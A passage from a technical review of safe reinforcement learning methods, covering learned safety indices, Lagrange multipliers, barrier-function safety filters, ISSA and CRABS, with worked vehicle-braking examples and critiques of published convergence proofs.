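Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy, multipliers and index converge with probability one to a local optimum. The proof treats the three updates as processes on three timescales. As in SSAC, the multipliers' learning rate must become vanishingly small compared with the policy's. The index's learning rate must in turn become vanishingly small compared with the multipliers', so that the policy and multipliers appear to have already converged on the index's timescale.

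For each timescale in turn, the proof first bounds the error from random sampling, then shows that the gap between the current loss and the loss at the local optimum keeps shrinking. The other assumptions are that states and actions come from bounded sets, that the networks are smooth, and that the critics are already accurate at every step.

A local optimum need not be a valid index. The theorem only guarantees convergence to a point where small changes to the parameters would not improve the loss, although Ma and colleagues describe the points of convergence in their published abstract as "the optimal safe policies and valid safety certificates". J(φ) could still be positive at such a point. It would also be positive if no choice of σ, n and k gave a valid index for the machine.

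The learning rates in the experiments did not follow the theorem either. Dividing each rate by its update interval gives an approximate speed for each of the three processes:

| | Update interval | Learning rate, start → end | Rate per learning step, start | Rate per learning step, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ → 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Multipliers | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ throughout | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
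| Index | 24 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ → 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

At the start, the multipliers' learning rate was only about a quarter higher than the index's. By the end, the policy's learning rate had fallen below the multipliers'. These figures are only a rough guide, because the experiments used the Adam optimiser, which rescales every gradient. But they mean the theorem cannot explain why the experiments worked.

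The proof for the multipliers also has a gap. The multiplier network can converge while the policy still violates the condition at some states, because the network's weights are updated using the average gradient over all states, and contributions from different states can cancel. The proof overlooks this when it infers from a nonzero gradient at one violating state that the network cannot have converged. For example, suppose a network has a single weight that gives every state the same multiplier. If half the states have g = 0.1 and the other half have g = −0.1, the average gradient is zero and training stops, although half the states violate the condition. A large network makes such cancellation less likely, but the proof does not rule it out.

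### Reward inside the index loss

The central lemma has a more basic problem, which neither the paper nor the slides discuss. The term Δ is minus the expected return of π*, the best policy under the current index. A different index allows different behaviour, so it changes the return and therefore Δ. For example, a vehicle at 5 m/s must start braking 6 m from the obstacle with k = 1 and 11 m away with k = 2. Both indices are valid and have J(φ) = 0, but L' is lower for k = 1 if braking earlier reduces the reward.

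This can be useful because it steers training away from needlessly cautious indices. Ma and colleagues list the policy's reward performance as a consideration for future index synthesis, although their loss already includes it. In one test, their learned index allowed slightly better task performance than a valid hand-designed index. They had not aimed for this, and suggested that the learned index was less conservative because it only had to work in the states the agent visited. The influence of return on L' is another possible explanation.

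The same influence can also push the index past the point where it stops being valid. Suppose that one sampled state in ten has φ above zero, with speeds spread evenly between 0 and 5 m/s, and that the condition can always be met in the rest. Under full braking, the expected violation is then 0.25·(1 − k)² for k below 1, and zero for k of 1 or more. Suppose also that the average return rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 by which k falls, because the vehicle can brake later. With λ_max = 20, the results are:

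| k | λ_max·J(φ) | Return relative to k = 1 | L' relative to k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

L' is lowest at k = 0.9, where the index fails at speeds above 4.5 m/s. Raising the ceiling λ_max moves the minimum closer to k = 1, but it never reaches 1. In this example the best value is k = 1 − 2/λ_max, which is 0.99 for a ceiling of 200. The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall of k below 1, while the gain in return grows in direct proportion to it, so the gain is always larger when the shortfall is small enough.

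### What the envelope theorem supplies

After the lemma, Ma and colleagues state as a theorem that minimising L' and minimising J(φ) give the same index. Their proof only cites the envelope theorem, a result from optimisation theory about how an optimal value changes with a parameter. A small change in a parameter also changes the best policy and multipliers. Under suitable conditions, the envelope theorem allows one to ignore those changes when calculating the slope of the optimal value, and to differentiate L' directly with respect to the parameter, holding the policy and multipliers fixed at their optimal values.

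This theorem supports the index update in FAC-SIS. Once the policy and multipliers have converged, the average of λ(s)·∇g is the correct gradient of L', and the algorithm does not need to work out how a new index would change the policy. It does not show that L' and J(φ) have the same minimum.

It shows how Δ changes. Where the condition holds with equality, g is zero, but its derivative with respect to the index parameters generally is not. Suppose k = 1.2, which is valid, and a vehicle is moving at 5 m/s, 7 m from the obstacle, so that φ = 0. If braking at rate b costs 0.1·b² per step, as in the SSAC example, the vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² to keep φ at zero, which requires a multiplier of 6.4. The derivative of g with respect to k equals the vehicle's speed after the step, 4.6 m/s. The state therefore adds 6.4 × 4.6, or about 29, to the gradient for k, which pushes k down. It adds nothing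 to the gradient of J(φ), because J(φ) is zero for every k near 1.2.

The push towards more reward therefore comes from states that satisfy the condition exactly. If the goal were only a valid index, an implementation could restrict the update to states where g is positive, which would follow the slides' definition of J(φ) more closely. Nothing in the update would then make a valid index less cautious.

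### Choosing the ceiling

The lemma also requires λ_max to exceed the optimal multiplier at every state where the condition can be met. In practice, nobody knows this bound in advance. In the braking example, if we count only the immediate cost of braking, the highest such multiplier is about 10/k, which is 10 for k = 1 and 20 for k = 0.5, so the bound changes as the index changes. Doubling the braking cost would double it. The bound also depends on how hard the vehicle can brake, and FAC-SIS is meant to work without this information. The paper's list of hyperparameters gives no value for λ_max.

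If the multiplier's ceiling, λ_max, is too low, a failure of the policy can look like a failure of the index. Suppose k = 1, the vehicle is at φ = 0 and 5 m/s, and λ_max = 8. The policy that minimises 0.1·b² + 8·g brakes at 4.2 m/s², and φ rises by about 0.06 in one step. Full braking would have kept φ from rising, so the index is valid at this state. But the multiplier has reached its ceiling and g is positive, which is the lemma's criterion for a state where the index fails.

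For some machines, no finite ceiling on the multiplier is high enough to separate states where the condition can be met from states where it cannot. Suppose the action that lowers φ most lies in the middle of the allowed range, as a steering angle might. Let a be the distance from that action, let g = a² − ε, and let the reward for moving away from it be a. The best permitted action is a = √ε, and its multiplier is 1/(2√ε), which is 5 for ε = 0.01 and 50 for ε = 0.0001. As the state approaches the edge of the region where the condition can be met, ε approaches zero and the multiplier grows without limit. A multiplier of 50 could therefore belong to either kind of state.

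With a very high ceiling λ_max, the multipliers keep rising at states where the index fails, and those states increasingly dominate the policy's loss. If such states are common early in training, when the index is still poor, the policy may learn little about the task.

### Replacing the formula with a neural network

Ma and colleagues also suggested neural networks as a richer form for the index. In 2023, *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* replaced the formula and its three parameters with a network that takes a state and returns the value of the certificate. Such a network could learn a curved boundary like φ = 1 − d + v²/10 even if the designer doesn't know the vehicle's braking limit.

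A formula built from distance and closing speed already ranks close, fast-approaching states as dangerous, but an untrained network does not. Training on the decrease condition alone cannot fix this, because a network that returned −1 everywhere would satisfy the condition and provide no protection. Barrier certificates in control theory must therefore meet further conditions. The certificate must be positive in states that break the safety rule and zero or less in states where the system may start. It must also not rise from zero or less to a positive value as the system moves.

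The 2023 method trains its network to reduce violations of such properties on transitions collected by the policy. The certificate therefore depends on how the current policy behaves. If the policy brakes late, states near the obstacle lead to collisions in the data, and the network should learn to mark them as unsafe even if a better policy could have stopped in time. As the policy improves, the set of states certified as safe can grow. The policy and the certificate still depend on each other, and the algorithm handles this by improving them in turn.

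The multi-step condition helps because the network learns about danger slowly from one-step comparisons. A vehicle travelling at 5 m/s, 3.5 m from the obstacle, crosses the 1 m limit five steps later if it does not brake. With one-step comparisons, the network must first learn that the state just before the violation is dangerous, then the one before that, and so on. Each stage relies on the network's earlier estimates, so any bias in them spreads. A five-step comparison links the starting state directly to the violation, but it varies more from run to run because it depends on five actions instead of one. The multi-step loss balances the bias against this variation.

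FAC-SIS also updates the policy by differentiating the critic Q_c, as SSAC does. The 2023 method instead adds an importance-sampling weight to the multi-step constraint to correct for data collected by an earlier version of the policy. If that version chose a certain braking action with probability 0.2 and the new policy would choose it with probability 0.6, the action counts three times as much. The algorithm can then estimate how a change to the policy would affect the constraint without a dynamics model or differentiating through the certificate.

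The method achieved near-zero violations in classic control tasks, robot collision avoidance and simulated driving, and in multiple tasks its certificates identified the regions where safety was achievable. These results are evidence only about the states the tests covered. A low loss on sampled transitions does not prove that the certificate is valid at states the agent never reached, where a network with many weights can behave less predictably than a formula with three parameters.

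### Stabler multipliers and a different convergence assumption

Unstable multipliers do more harm when the index is also being learned, because the index gradient contains λ(s) and every swing in the multipliers moves the index too. The augmented Lagrangian method that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026 reduces these swings with a quadratic penalty and a regression target for the multiplier network. On the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, it oscillated less than an otherwise identical version that used gradient ascent. Its convergence proof assumes that the policy solves its current problem exactly before each multiplier update, instead of assuming widely separated timescales. Together with convexity assumptions, this gives a global optimum instead of a local one. In practice, Zhang and colleagues approximate the exact solution with 200 policy updates between multiplier updates. The proof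 does not cover joint synthesis, because it requires a fixed constraint and bounded multipliers. While an index is still invalid, the regression target λ + ρ·g keeps rising at the states where the index fails. Even with stable multipliers, the outer step would need a loss that separates the validity of the index from the reward it permits.

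## The case for filtering actions with a barrier function

SSAC and FAC-SIS make an agent safe only to the extent that training has succeeded. A safety filter avoids this dependence by checking each of the policy's actions before the machine executes it. If the action meets the decrease condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest action that meets the condition.

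Supporters of filters stress that they work with any policy. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) presents filters as a way to keep any task policy safe by detecting and modifying actions that could lead to a later violation. According to *Characterizing Safety* (2019), engineers commonly start with a controller without verifying that it is safe, or even that it respects the machine's limits, and rely on the filter to ensure both.

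The argument assumes that the certificate is valid and that a model correctly predicts how each action will change its value. If both hold, the filter can find an action that meets the condition at every step, so a system that starts with φ ≤ 0 stays there regardless of how good the policy is. Yang and colleagues trace the lack of a constraint-satisfying solution to two causes, a poorly trained policy and a badly designed constraint. In their emergency-braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps broke its constraint, and extending training to 10,000 steps largely solved the problem. A filter can remove the first cause from the start, but it cannot fix a badly designed constraint.

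### The nearest safe action

For many machines, the rate at which φ changes is a linear function of the action. Control theorists call such machines control-affine. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ½·‖a − a_π‖² subject to p(s) + q(s)·a ≤ 0

Here a_π is the action the policy proposes and a is the action the machine will execute. The vector q(s) measures how strongly each part of the action affects φ. The number p(s) contains everything that does not depend on the action, including the required rate of decrease. This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear. *Characterizing Safety* points out that it has at most one solution, because the objective is strictly convex.

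To solve it, attach a multiplier μ ≥ 0 to the constraint and form the Lagrangian:

½·‖a − a_π‖² + μ·(p + q·a)

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = a_π − μq, so the filter moves the action in the direction that lowers φ fastest. If the proposed action already meets the condition, μ is zero. If it does not, the solution must meet the condition exactly, so p + q·a_π − μ‖q‖² = 0. The two cases combine into one formula:

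μ(s) = max{0, p + q·a_π} / ‖q‖²

*Control Barrier Functionals* (2022), which extends barrier methods to systems with time delays, uses the same derivation. It notes that when the objective is convex and the constraint is linear, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for a solution to be optimal.

In the braking example with k = 1, φ changes at the rate v − b, where b is the braking rate, so p = v and q = −1. When the vehicle is 4 m from the obstacle and moving at 3 m/s, φ = 0. If the policy then proposes braking at 1 m/s², the multiplier is 3 − 1 = 2, and the filter returns 1 + 2 = 3 m/s². If the policy proposes 2 m/s², the multiplier is 1, and for any proposal of 3 m/s² or more it is zero. Zhao and colleagues leave the ½ out of the objective, which doubles the multiplier (to 4 in the first case) but doesn't change the braking.

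The formula divides by ‖q‖², so it is undefined when the action has no effect on φ. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) sets the correction to zero in that case. This is harmless for a valid barrier function, because the condition then holds for every action, but not for a filter built on the original index φ_0, which no action affects immediately.

The formula also ignores limits on the action. Suppose the vehicle is traveling at 6 m/s, above its top speed of 5 m/s, and is 7 m from the obstacle, so φ is again zero. If the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s², the formula gives a multiplier of 5 and braking of 6 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². With this limit included, full braking minimizes the Lagrangian for every multiplier μ of 4 or more, and the minimum is 8 + μ. This grows without bound as μ rises, so no finite multiplier solves the problem. Full braking would still stop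 the vehicle 3.4 m from the obstacle. The failure comes from the index, which is invalid at that speed, so the filter needs a fallback rule for such states.

### How the two multipliers are related

The filter's multiplier is a function of the state, like the output of a multiplier network. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines it for every state and time, and *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) writes its filter's solution as two functions, one for the action and one for the multipliers.

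The two kinds of multiplier are equal in one special case. The first braking calculation with multipliers minimised a penalty of b² at a single instant and gave λ = 2v. A filter without the ½ solves the same problem when the proposed braking is zero, so its multiplier is also 2v, or 6 at 3 m/s. Both methods also reveal when no action meets the condition. The network's multiplier keeps growing over many updates, whereas the filter's program has no solution, so the failure is apparent at once.

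The filter's multiplier and a trained multiplier generally differ because they belong to different objectives. The filter's multiplier measures how far the proposed action is from an acceptable one, and it falls to zero if the policy learns to brake properly. A trained multiplier measures how much reward the policy loses by meeting the condition at that state, so it stays positive even under the best policy. The filter can calculate its multiplier from p and q, even for an unvisited state, while the network has to learn its multiplier from samples but doesn't need a model.

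### Why the nearest action may not be the best one

Because a filter accounts for only one step, it can choose an action that leads to a higher penalty in the long run. Suppose a vehicle is 10 m from the obstacle and moving at 5 m/s, and braking at a rate b carries a penalty of b² per second. If the policy never brakes, the filter does nothing until the vehicle is 6 m away. It then brakes at a rate equal to the current speed, which holds φ at zero, for a total penalty of 12.5.

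A policy that looks ahead could brake at 1.33 m/s² from the start. After 1.5 seconds, the vehicle would be 4 m away at 3 m/s, with φ = 0 for the first time. Braking from then on at a rate numerically equal to the speed brings the total penalty to 7.2. Both runs satisfy the decrease condition throughout. The filter would allow the run with the lower penalty, but correcting the other policy's actions would never produce it.

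SSAC searches directly for the run with the higher return, because its policy maximises return over the whole future subject to the condition. A policy whose actions are filtered can also learn to brake early, but only if its training rewards early braking.

The difference can also determine whether the agent completes its task. If the goal lies directly behind an obstacle and the policy keeps proposing to drive straight ahead, the filter brings the vehicle to a near standstill in front of it. Each correction is as small as possible, but the vehicle never goes around the obstacle. Kushwaha and Biron list this deadlock and states where the filter's program has no solution as the open problem for barrier methods that impose a hard filter.

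### Barrier condition and index condition

Many filters use the condition for a control barrier function instead of the decrease condition. In discrete time, a common version with a rate of 0.1 is

h(s') ≥ (1 − 0.1)·h(s)

When h = 2, the barrier condition requires the next value of h to be at least 1.8. The decrease condition is much looser at the same state, where φ = −h = −2, because it allows any next value up to φ' = 0. In the table, both conditions are written in terms of φ, and the required drop for the index is η = 0.1.

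| φ now | Highest next value, barrier condition | Highest next value, index condition |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

At 5 m/s and 8 m from the obstacle, the vehicle is inside the safe set, with φ = −2. Without braking, φ would rise to −1.5 over a 0.1 s time step. The index condition allows this, but the barrier condition requires braking at about 2.9 m/s². At this speed, the barrier condition starts to require braking 11 m from the obstacle, and the index condition only at 6.5 m. The index condition therefore leaves the policy more freedom, but makes the filter brake more abruptly when it intervenes. If the vehicle is still moving at 5 m/s when φ reaches zero, it must immediately brake at about 4.8 m/s².

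Outside the set, the barrier condition requires a drop proportional to φ, so it is stricter than the index condition when φ is above 1 and more lenient when φ is below 1. It also doesn't require the system to return to the set in any finite number of steps. A system that starts at φ = 0.5 and does only what the barrier condition requires is at 0.3 after five steps and at 0.05 after 22, while the index condition returns it to zero in five steps.

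Both conditions keep the set φ ≤ 0 forward invariant when suitable actions exist. Yang and colleagues observe that the definition of a control barrier function specifies what the function must achieve but not how to construct one. They regard the safety index as one design rule for this.

### What an error in the model does

A filter can allow a safety violation if its predictions are inaccurate. Suppose the vehicle is 4 m from the obstacle at 3 m/s, the filter updates continuously with η = 0, and the brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes. At every instant, the filter correctly calculates from its model that the vehicle should brake at a rate equal to its speed, but the vehicle achieves only 0.9 times that rate. It travels 3.33 m before stopping 0.67 m from the obstacle, inside the 1 m limit.

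A positive η would compensate for this error. If the filter had to lower φ by a third of a unit per second whenever φ was above zero, the extra braking would cancel the effect of the weak brakes. But to choose η, the designer has to know roughly how large the error is. SSAC would learn from transitions of the actual vehicle, so its data would already include the effect of the weaker brakes.

### ISSA: filtering without equations of motion

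The quadratic program requires formulas for p and q, which engineers often lack for a complex robot. The implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021 and later extended, needs only a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. This can be a simulator or a neural network trained to predict motion. Zhao and colleagues call the method model-free because it uses no equations, but it still has to query a model.

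Working without equations also removes the assumption of linearity. The safe actions lie on one side of a flat boundary if the machine is control-affine, but otherwise they can form any shape, including several separate regions. Zhao and colleagues criticize an earlier safety layer by Dalal and colleagues (2018) on this point, because it learned a linear model of how each action would change the cost. That model becomes inaccurate in Safety Gym, where the physics is strongly nonlinear. The layer also used the raw cost, so a safe action might not exist.

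Before the robot operates, the designer uses its limits on speed and acceleration to choose σ, n and k so that every state has a safe action. During operation, ISSA searches for a safe action close to the one proposed.

The design rule given earlier assumes a time step close to zero. Zhao and colleagues show why this matters using a simple wheeled robot that drives forward at constant speed and starts in an unsafe state. Over 100 steps of 0.01 s, a filter using the continuous-time condition let the safety index jump to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. With the discrete-time condition, the index fell steadily to below zero.

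For longer time steps they fix n at 1 and give a second rule. The margin σ must exceed the greatest distance the robot can lose in one step, and k must satisfy

(η_0/dt + v_max) / k ≤ min{|a_min|, a_max}

where dt is the time step and η_0 sets the required decrease. The paper prints this inequality without the division by k, but its proof includes it. In the braking example, suppose that the vehicle can also accelerate at 5 m/s² and that dt = 0.1 s. With k = 1, η_0 would have to be zero, so the vehicle need not return to the safe set. With k = 1.2, η_0 can be as high as 0.1. The margin σ must be just over 0.5 m, so at 5 m/s φ reaches zero about 7.5 m from the obstacle instead of 6 m. Under the inequality as printed, η_0 would have to be zero for any k.

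ISSA then requires a decrease of η = η_0·|cos α| at each step, where α is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the obstacle. If the robot moves sideways past the obstacle, η falls to zero, and a robot outside the safe set could circle the obstacle forever. To prevent this, an additional routine acts when φ is positive and |cos α| is small. It forces a substantial change in speed if the robot is moving at less than half its top speed, and a turn otherwise.

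### Searching for the boundary of safe actions

If the proposed action fails the check, ISSA searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. It moves away from the proposal in several random directions, doubling the step length each time and querying the simulator after each step. It discards any direction that leaves the allowed range. Once it reaches a safe action, it repeatedly halves the interval between that action and the last unsafe one until the interval is smaller than a set tolerance. Of the safe actions it has found, it executes the one closest to the proposal.

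The vehicle is again 4 m away at 3 m/s, with k = 1, η = 0, no safety margin and a time step of 0.1 s. The policy proposes braking at 1 m/s², and the first step of the search is 0.5. The search towards harder braking tries 1.5 and 2.5, which are unsafe, and then 4.5, which is safe. It then repeatedly halves the interval, trying 3.5, 3.0, 2.75, 2.875 and 2.8125. With a tolerance of 0.1, it stops there and returns 2.875 m/s², the lowest rate it has found to be safe. The exact answer is 2.857. The search takes eight queries and does not use the fact that φ changes at the rate v − b.

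If every direction fails, ISSA tests a grid of actions and refines the grid until it finds a safe action, called the anchor. It then searches along the line from the proposal to the anchor. Because the step size doubles, this search can overshoot the anchor. If it does, ISSA searches back from the anchor towards the proposal.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a safe action after finitely many queries if one exists, but they do not prove that it finds the nearest one. Using more directions gives a better result. On one task, the return was about a quarter lower with three directions than with ten.

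The proof also assumes that the safe actions fill at least a small cube, which rules out having only one safe action, as can happen at the limit of the continuous-time rule. At 5 m/s with k = 1 and φ = 0, only braking at exactly 5 m/s² is safe, and a grid could miss it. With k = 1.2, braking at any rate above about 4.2 m/s² is safe. But a larger k makes the robot more cautious, so Zhao and colleagues recommend the smallest k that leaves a safe action in every state.

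### Guarantees and the need for a resettable simulator

ISSA's guarantees come from two theorems. For time steps close to zero, a robot that starts with both φ ≤ 0 and φ_0 ≤ 0 never leaves that set. For longer steps, the second design rule and the extra routine give the same result, and they also bring a robot that starts outside the set into it in finite time. Both theorems assume deterministic motion, in addition to the first design rule's assumptions about the robot and its obstacles. One of these, that at most one obstacle is critical at a time, is stricter with longer steps because an obstacle already counts as critical if its index could reach zero within one step.

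The theorems also assume that the answers to the queries are correct. In Safety Gym, Zhao and colleagues ensured this by testing each candidate action in the physics simulator and then restoring its previous state, so the robot acted in the same simulator used for the tests. ISSA recorded no violations there, though it lost some reward on several tasks. The main benchmark runs used η = 0, so they did not test the guaranteed return to the safe set. A separate test of that guarantee started the robot in unsafe states, and it returned within 100 steps in every experiment.

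The queries account for almost all of the computing time, about 98% in one test. A single correction took 0.08 seconds for a simple robot with two controls and ten search directions. It took 0.46 seconds for a four-legged robot with twelve controls and twenty directions, which is too slow for a controller that acts every tenth of a second. The directions are independent, so a parallel computer can search them all at once. Without parallel computing, the computing time could grow quickly with the number of controls. If only half the range of each control were safe, one in 4,096 combinations of twelve controls would be safe.

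A physical robot cannot try an action and then undo it, so using ISSA on one requires a separate simulator that can start from the robot's current state, including its speed, load and the positions of nearby obstacles. Any difference between the simulator and the robot has the same effect as the weak brakes in the example above. Zhao and colleagues suggest, as future work, replacing the simulator with a faster learned model and accounting for that model's errors.

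## The case for certifying the policy on a learned model before it acts

A filter needs an accurate model before the machine moves. For a new machine, the data for that model may have to come from running the machine, which is dangerous without a model. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) addresses this problem with co-trained barrier certificates for safe reinforcement learning (CRABS). CRABS starts with a policy that is safe but earns little reward. In each round of training, it learns a certificate for the current policy, checks the certificate against a learned model with a margin for error, and explores only inside the region the certificate covers.

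The case for certifying a policy on a learned model rests on the claim that methods which learn from costs must violate a constraint to discover a danger, so they can reduce violations during training but never eliminate them. The safety index in SSAC gives an earlier warning, but the policy still acts before it learns. A learned model can predict a crash that has never happened, so the policy can be checked before it acts. This argument applies when nobody has an accurate model at the outset. ISSA did not need to certify a policy because it could query the simulator in which the robot acted.

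CRABS also has to show that the current policy's own actions keep the system safe. A valid index guarantees only that a suitable action exists, so finding one is not enough to certify the policy.

### An earlier method with known dynamics

In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) had already trained a policy together with two certificates: a barrier function and a Lyapunov-like function, which falls as the system approaches its goal. Some earlier methods learned the barrier function first, by classifying states as safe or unsafe, and then looked for a policy, so the barrier function could turn out to be invalid for that policy. In a test on a cart balancing a pole, Jin and colleagues first left out the barrier function. The system headed for its goal from all five starting states they plotted, but it crossed the unsafe region from four of them. When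 they included the barrier function, the system no longer crossed that region.

The method used the exact equations of motion, so it did not need to explore. Its training loss averaged each barrier condition over 500 sampled states, so slack at some states could offset violations at others. Jin and colleagues therefore added a check on a grid of points. If a quantity can change by at most L per unit of distance, it is negative everywhere as long as it lies below −L·τ at every grid point, where τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point.

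Their grid, with 500 points per set and a tolerance L·τ of 0.0001, looks too coarse for this check. The pendulum's states fill a rectangle of 2π by 10, so τ is about 0.25 if the points are evenly spaced. The tolerance would then suffice only if the quantity changed by less than 0.0004 per unit of distance. For a drone with six state dimensions, 500 points give fewer than three per dimension.

### What CRABS requires of a certificate

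CRABS uses the barrier sign convention, so h is at least zero in the region it certifies. It must meet the three requirements of any barrier certificate: h is at least zero at the starting state, h is negative at every state that breaks the safety rule, and the policy never moves the system from a state where h is at least zero to one where h is negative. CRABS applies the third requirement to every next state that the model considers possible. The certified region can't contain inevitably unsafe states, because a system starting from one would eventually leave the region. The requirements don't constrain what the policy does outside the region, so a system that leaves it has no guarantee of returning.

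Luo and Ma build the first two requirements into the formula for h, so training has to satisfy only the third:

h(s) = 1 − Softplus(f(s) − f(s_0)) − B(s)

Here f is a neural network and s_0 is the starting state. The designer writes B by hand so that it is about zero in safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones, which makes h negative in unsafe states. At the starting state, h is about 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 whatever the network's weights are. In the experiments, B reaches 1 only when an angle or position exceeds its limit by 1%, so the formula could still certify states just past the limit.

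### A model with a margin for error

The third requirement depends on which next states are possible under the model. CRABS trains five neural networks to predict the next state and treats their predictions as the set of possible next states. The certificate must hold for all of them.

In the braking example, take h = d − 1 − v and a vehicle that is 4 m from the obstacle at 3 m/s, so h = 0. Suppose the five networks disagree about how much of the commanded braking the vehicle will deliver. After a time step of 0.1 s, the predicted values of h are:

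| Braking delivered, as a share of the command | h after commanding 3 m/s² | h after commanding 3.2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.017 | 0.002 |
| 95% | −0.001 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| 105% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| 110% | 0.047 | 0.070 |

CRABS would not certify a policy that brakes at 3 m/s² here, although the middle network predicts it is safe. CRABS could certify one that brakes at 3.2 m/s². If more data narrowed the disagreement to between 98% and 102%, braking at 2.92 m/s² would be enough for certification. The certified region can therefore grow as the model improves, even if the policy stays the same.

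The networks may also agree on a wrong prediction. All five learn from the same data and differ only in their initial weights and the random batches they train on. If the data come from a dry road, the networks may all overestimate how well the car can brake on a wet one. Luo and Ma describe the ensemble as a heuristic and do not claim a formal safety guarantee. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) instead estimates the uncertainty in the barrier condition with adaptive conformal prediction, which sets a margin based on the size of past prediction errors and keeps adjusting it.

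### Searching for the worst state

To test the third requirement, CRABS looks for a counterexample. For a state s in the certified region, let U(s) be the highest value of −h(s') among the predicted next states. A positive U(s) means that the policy might leave the region from s. The training loss for the certificate is the highest U anywhere in the region:

C* = max U(s) over all states with h(s) ≥ 0

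If C* is zero or less, the requirement holds at every certified state. FAC-SIS averages violations over states in the replay buffer, so a rare failure has little effect on its loss. In CRABS, a single failure makes C* positive, and the method can find that failure in a state the agent has never visited.

Finding the maximum is difficult because U can have many separate peaks. CRABS keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves each one uphill on U with some random noise, using the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. The noise stops the candidates from all gathering on one peak. Because h changes only slightly with each training step, the search continues from the previous candidates. CRABS then changes h to reduce U at the peaks it has found. But if the search misses the highest peak, CRABS can accept an invalid certificate.

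### What the search multiplier does

The search's constraint, h(s) ≥ 0, has a Lagrange multiplier, ν. This multiplier matters when the worst state lies on the boundary of the certified region, because changing h then also changes which states the region contains.

Suppose the certificate in the braking example were h = d − 1 − k·v with k = 0.5, and the policy always braked fully. The worst certified state is 3.5 m from the obstacle at 5 m/s, where h = 0. One step later, h = −0.225, so the certificate fails. The derivative of −h(s') with respect to k is 4.5, the vehicle's speed after the step. Taken alone, this says that k should fall. But a lower k would move the boundary towards the obstacle and admit states that are more dangerous still. The full derivative of C* includes this effect:

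derivative of −h(s') + ν × derivative of h(s) = 4.5 + 1 × (−5) = −0.5

Here ν is 1, because starting a metre further away would raise h by 1 both before and after the step. The result is negative, so training should raise k, and the failure disappears at k = 0.95. Without the multiplier, training would move k in the wrong direction. FAC-SIS has no such term, and a violation that starts inside the set lowers its k.

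CRABS uses its multiplier ν only to correct the certificate, whereas SSAC and FAC-SIS put λ(s) in the policy's loss as a penalty for each state. CRABS recalculates ν for the worst states it has just found, and sets it to zero if the worst state lies inside the region, however serious the failure there. The search also uses a fixed penalty of 1,000 to keep candidates inside the region. Neither ν nor this penalty appears in the policy's loss.

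### Enlarging the region and exploring inside it

Training can remove a failure by excluding the state where it occurs. Repeated exclusions would shrink the certified region until the agent had nowhere to explore. CRABS therefore adds a regulariser to the certificate's loss, the average of max{h_old(s) − h(s), 0}, where h_old is the certificate from the previous round. If this term is zero, the new region contains the old one. Its weight is only 0.001, so it encourages the region to grow but does not guarantee that it will.

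Each round then has four stages:

1. The agent explores. At each step CRABS draws 100 noisy versions of the policy's action and uses one whose predicted next states all lie in the certified region. If there is none, it uses the policy's own action, which the certificate has already covered.
2. CRABS retrains the five dynamics networks on all the data so far.
3. It trains a new certificate for the current policy.
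4. It improves the policy's reward with a modified version of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, which gives a very low value to any action that might leave the region. It also searches for the worst certified state under the new policy and changes the policy to reduce U there.

The fallback in the first stage is an advantage over an ordinary filter, which fails when it cannot find an action that meets its condition. But the fallback is only as reliable as the certificate. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a fixed, handwritten one, the agent earned little reward and violated the safety rule many times. They suggest that the fallback policy sometimes had no action that would keep the agent inside the hand-designed region.

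Two misprints could mislead anyone implementing the method. The exploration algorithm accepts actions with U up to 1, which would allow h to fall to −1; the limit should be zero, as in the appendix. The search objective subtracts its penalty from candidates inside the certified region instead of those outside it.

### Putting a learned barrier inside a planner

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also learn a barrier function and an ensemble of dynamics models, but they check plans instead of certifying a policy. At each step, their model predictive control method, PECTS, simulates many sequences of 25 or 40 actions, chooses the safe sequence with the highest predicted reward, executes its first action and plans again.

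PECTS starts without the safety rule. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, so the robot can learn where obstacles are without hitting them. Training uses a loss that penalises barrier values with the wrong sign at these states and failures of the barrier condition at states the robot has visited, and does not search for a worst case.

Because the dynamics are random, the barrier condition concerns the expected next value of h, which must be at least 0.95 times the current one. PECTS enforces a stricter version that is easier to calculate:

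h(mean next state) − L·(spread of next states) ≥ 0.95·h(s)

L limits how fast h can change from state to state, and PECTS uses a type of network that enforces it. On the slippery road where φ moves to 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, SSAC's critic averages the two to zero and finds no violation. PECTS would subtract at least 0.1 for the spread and reject the action.

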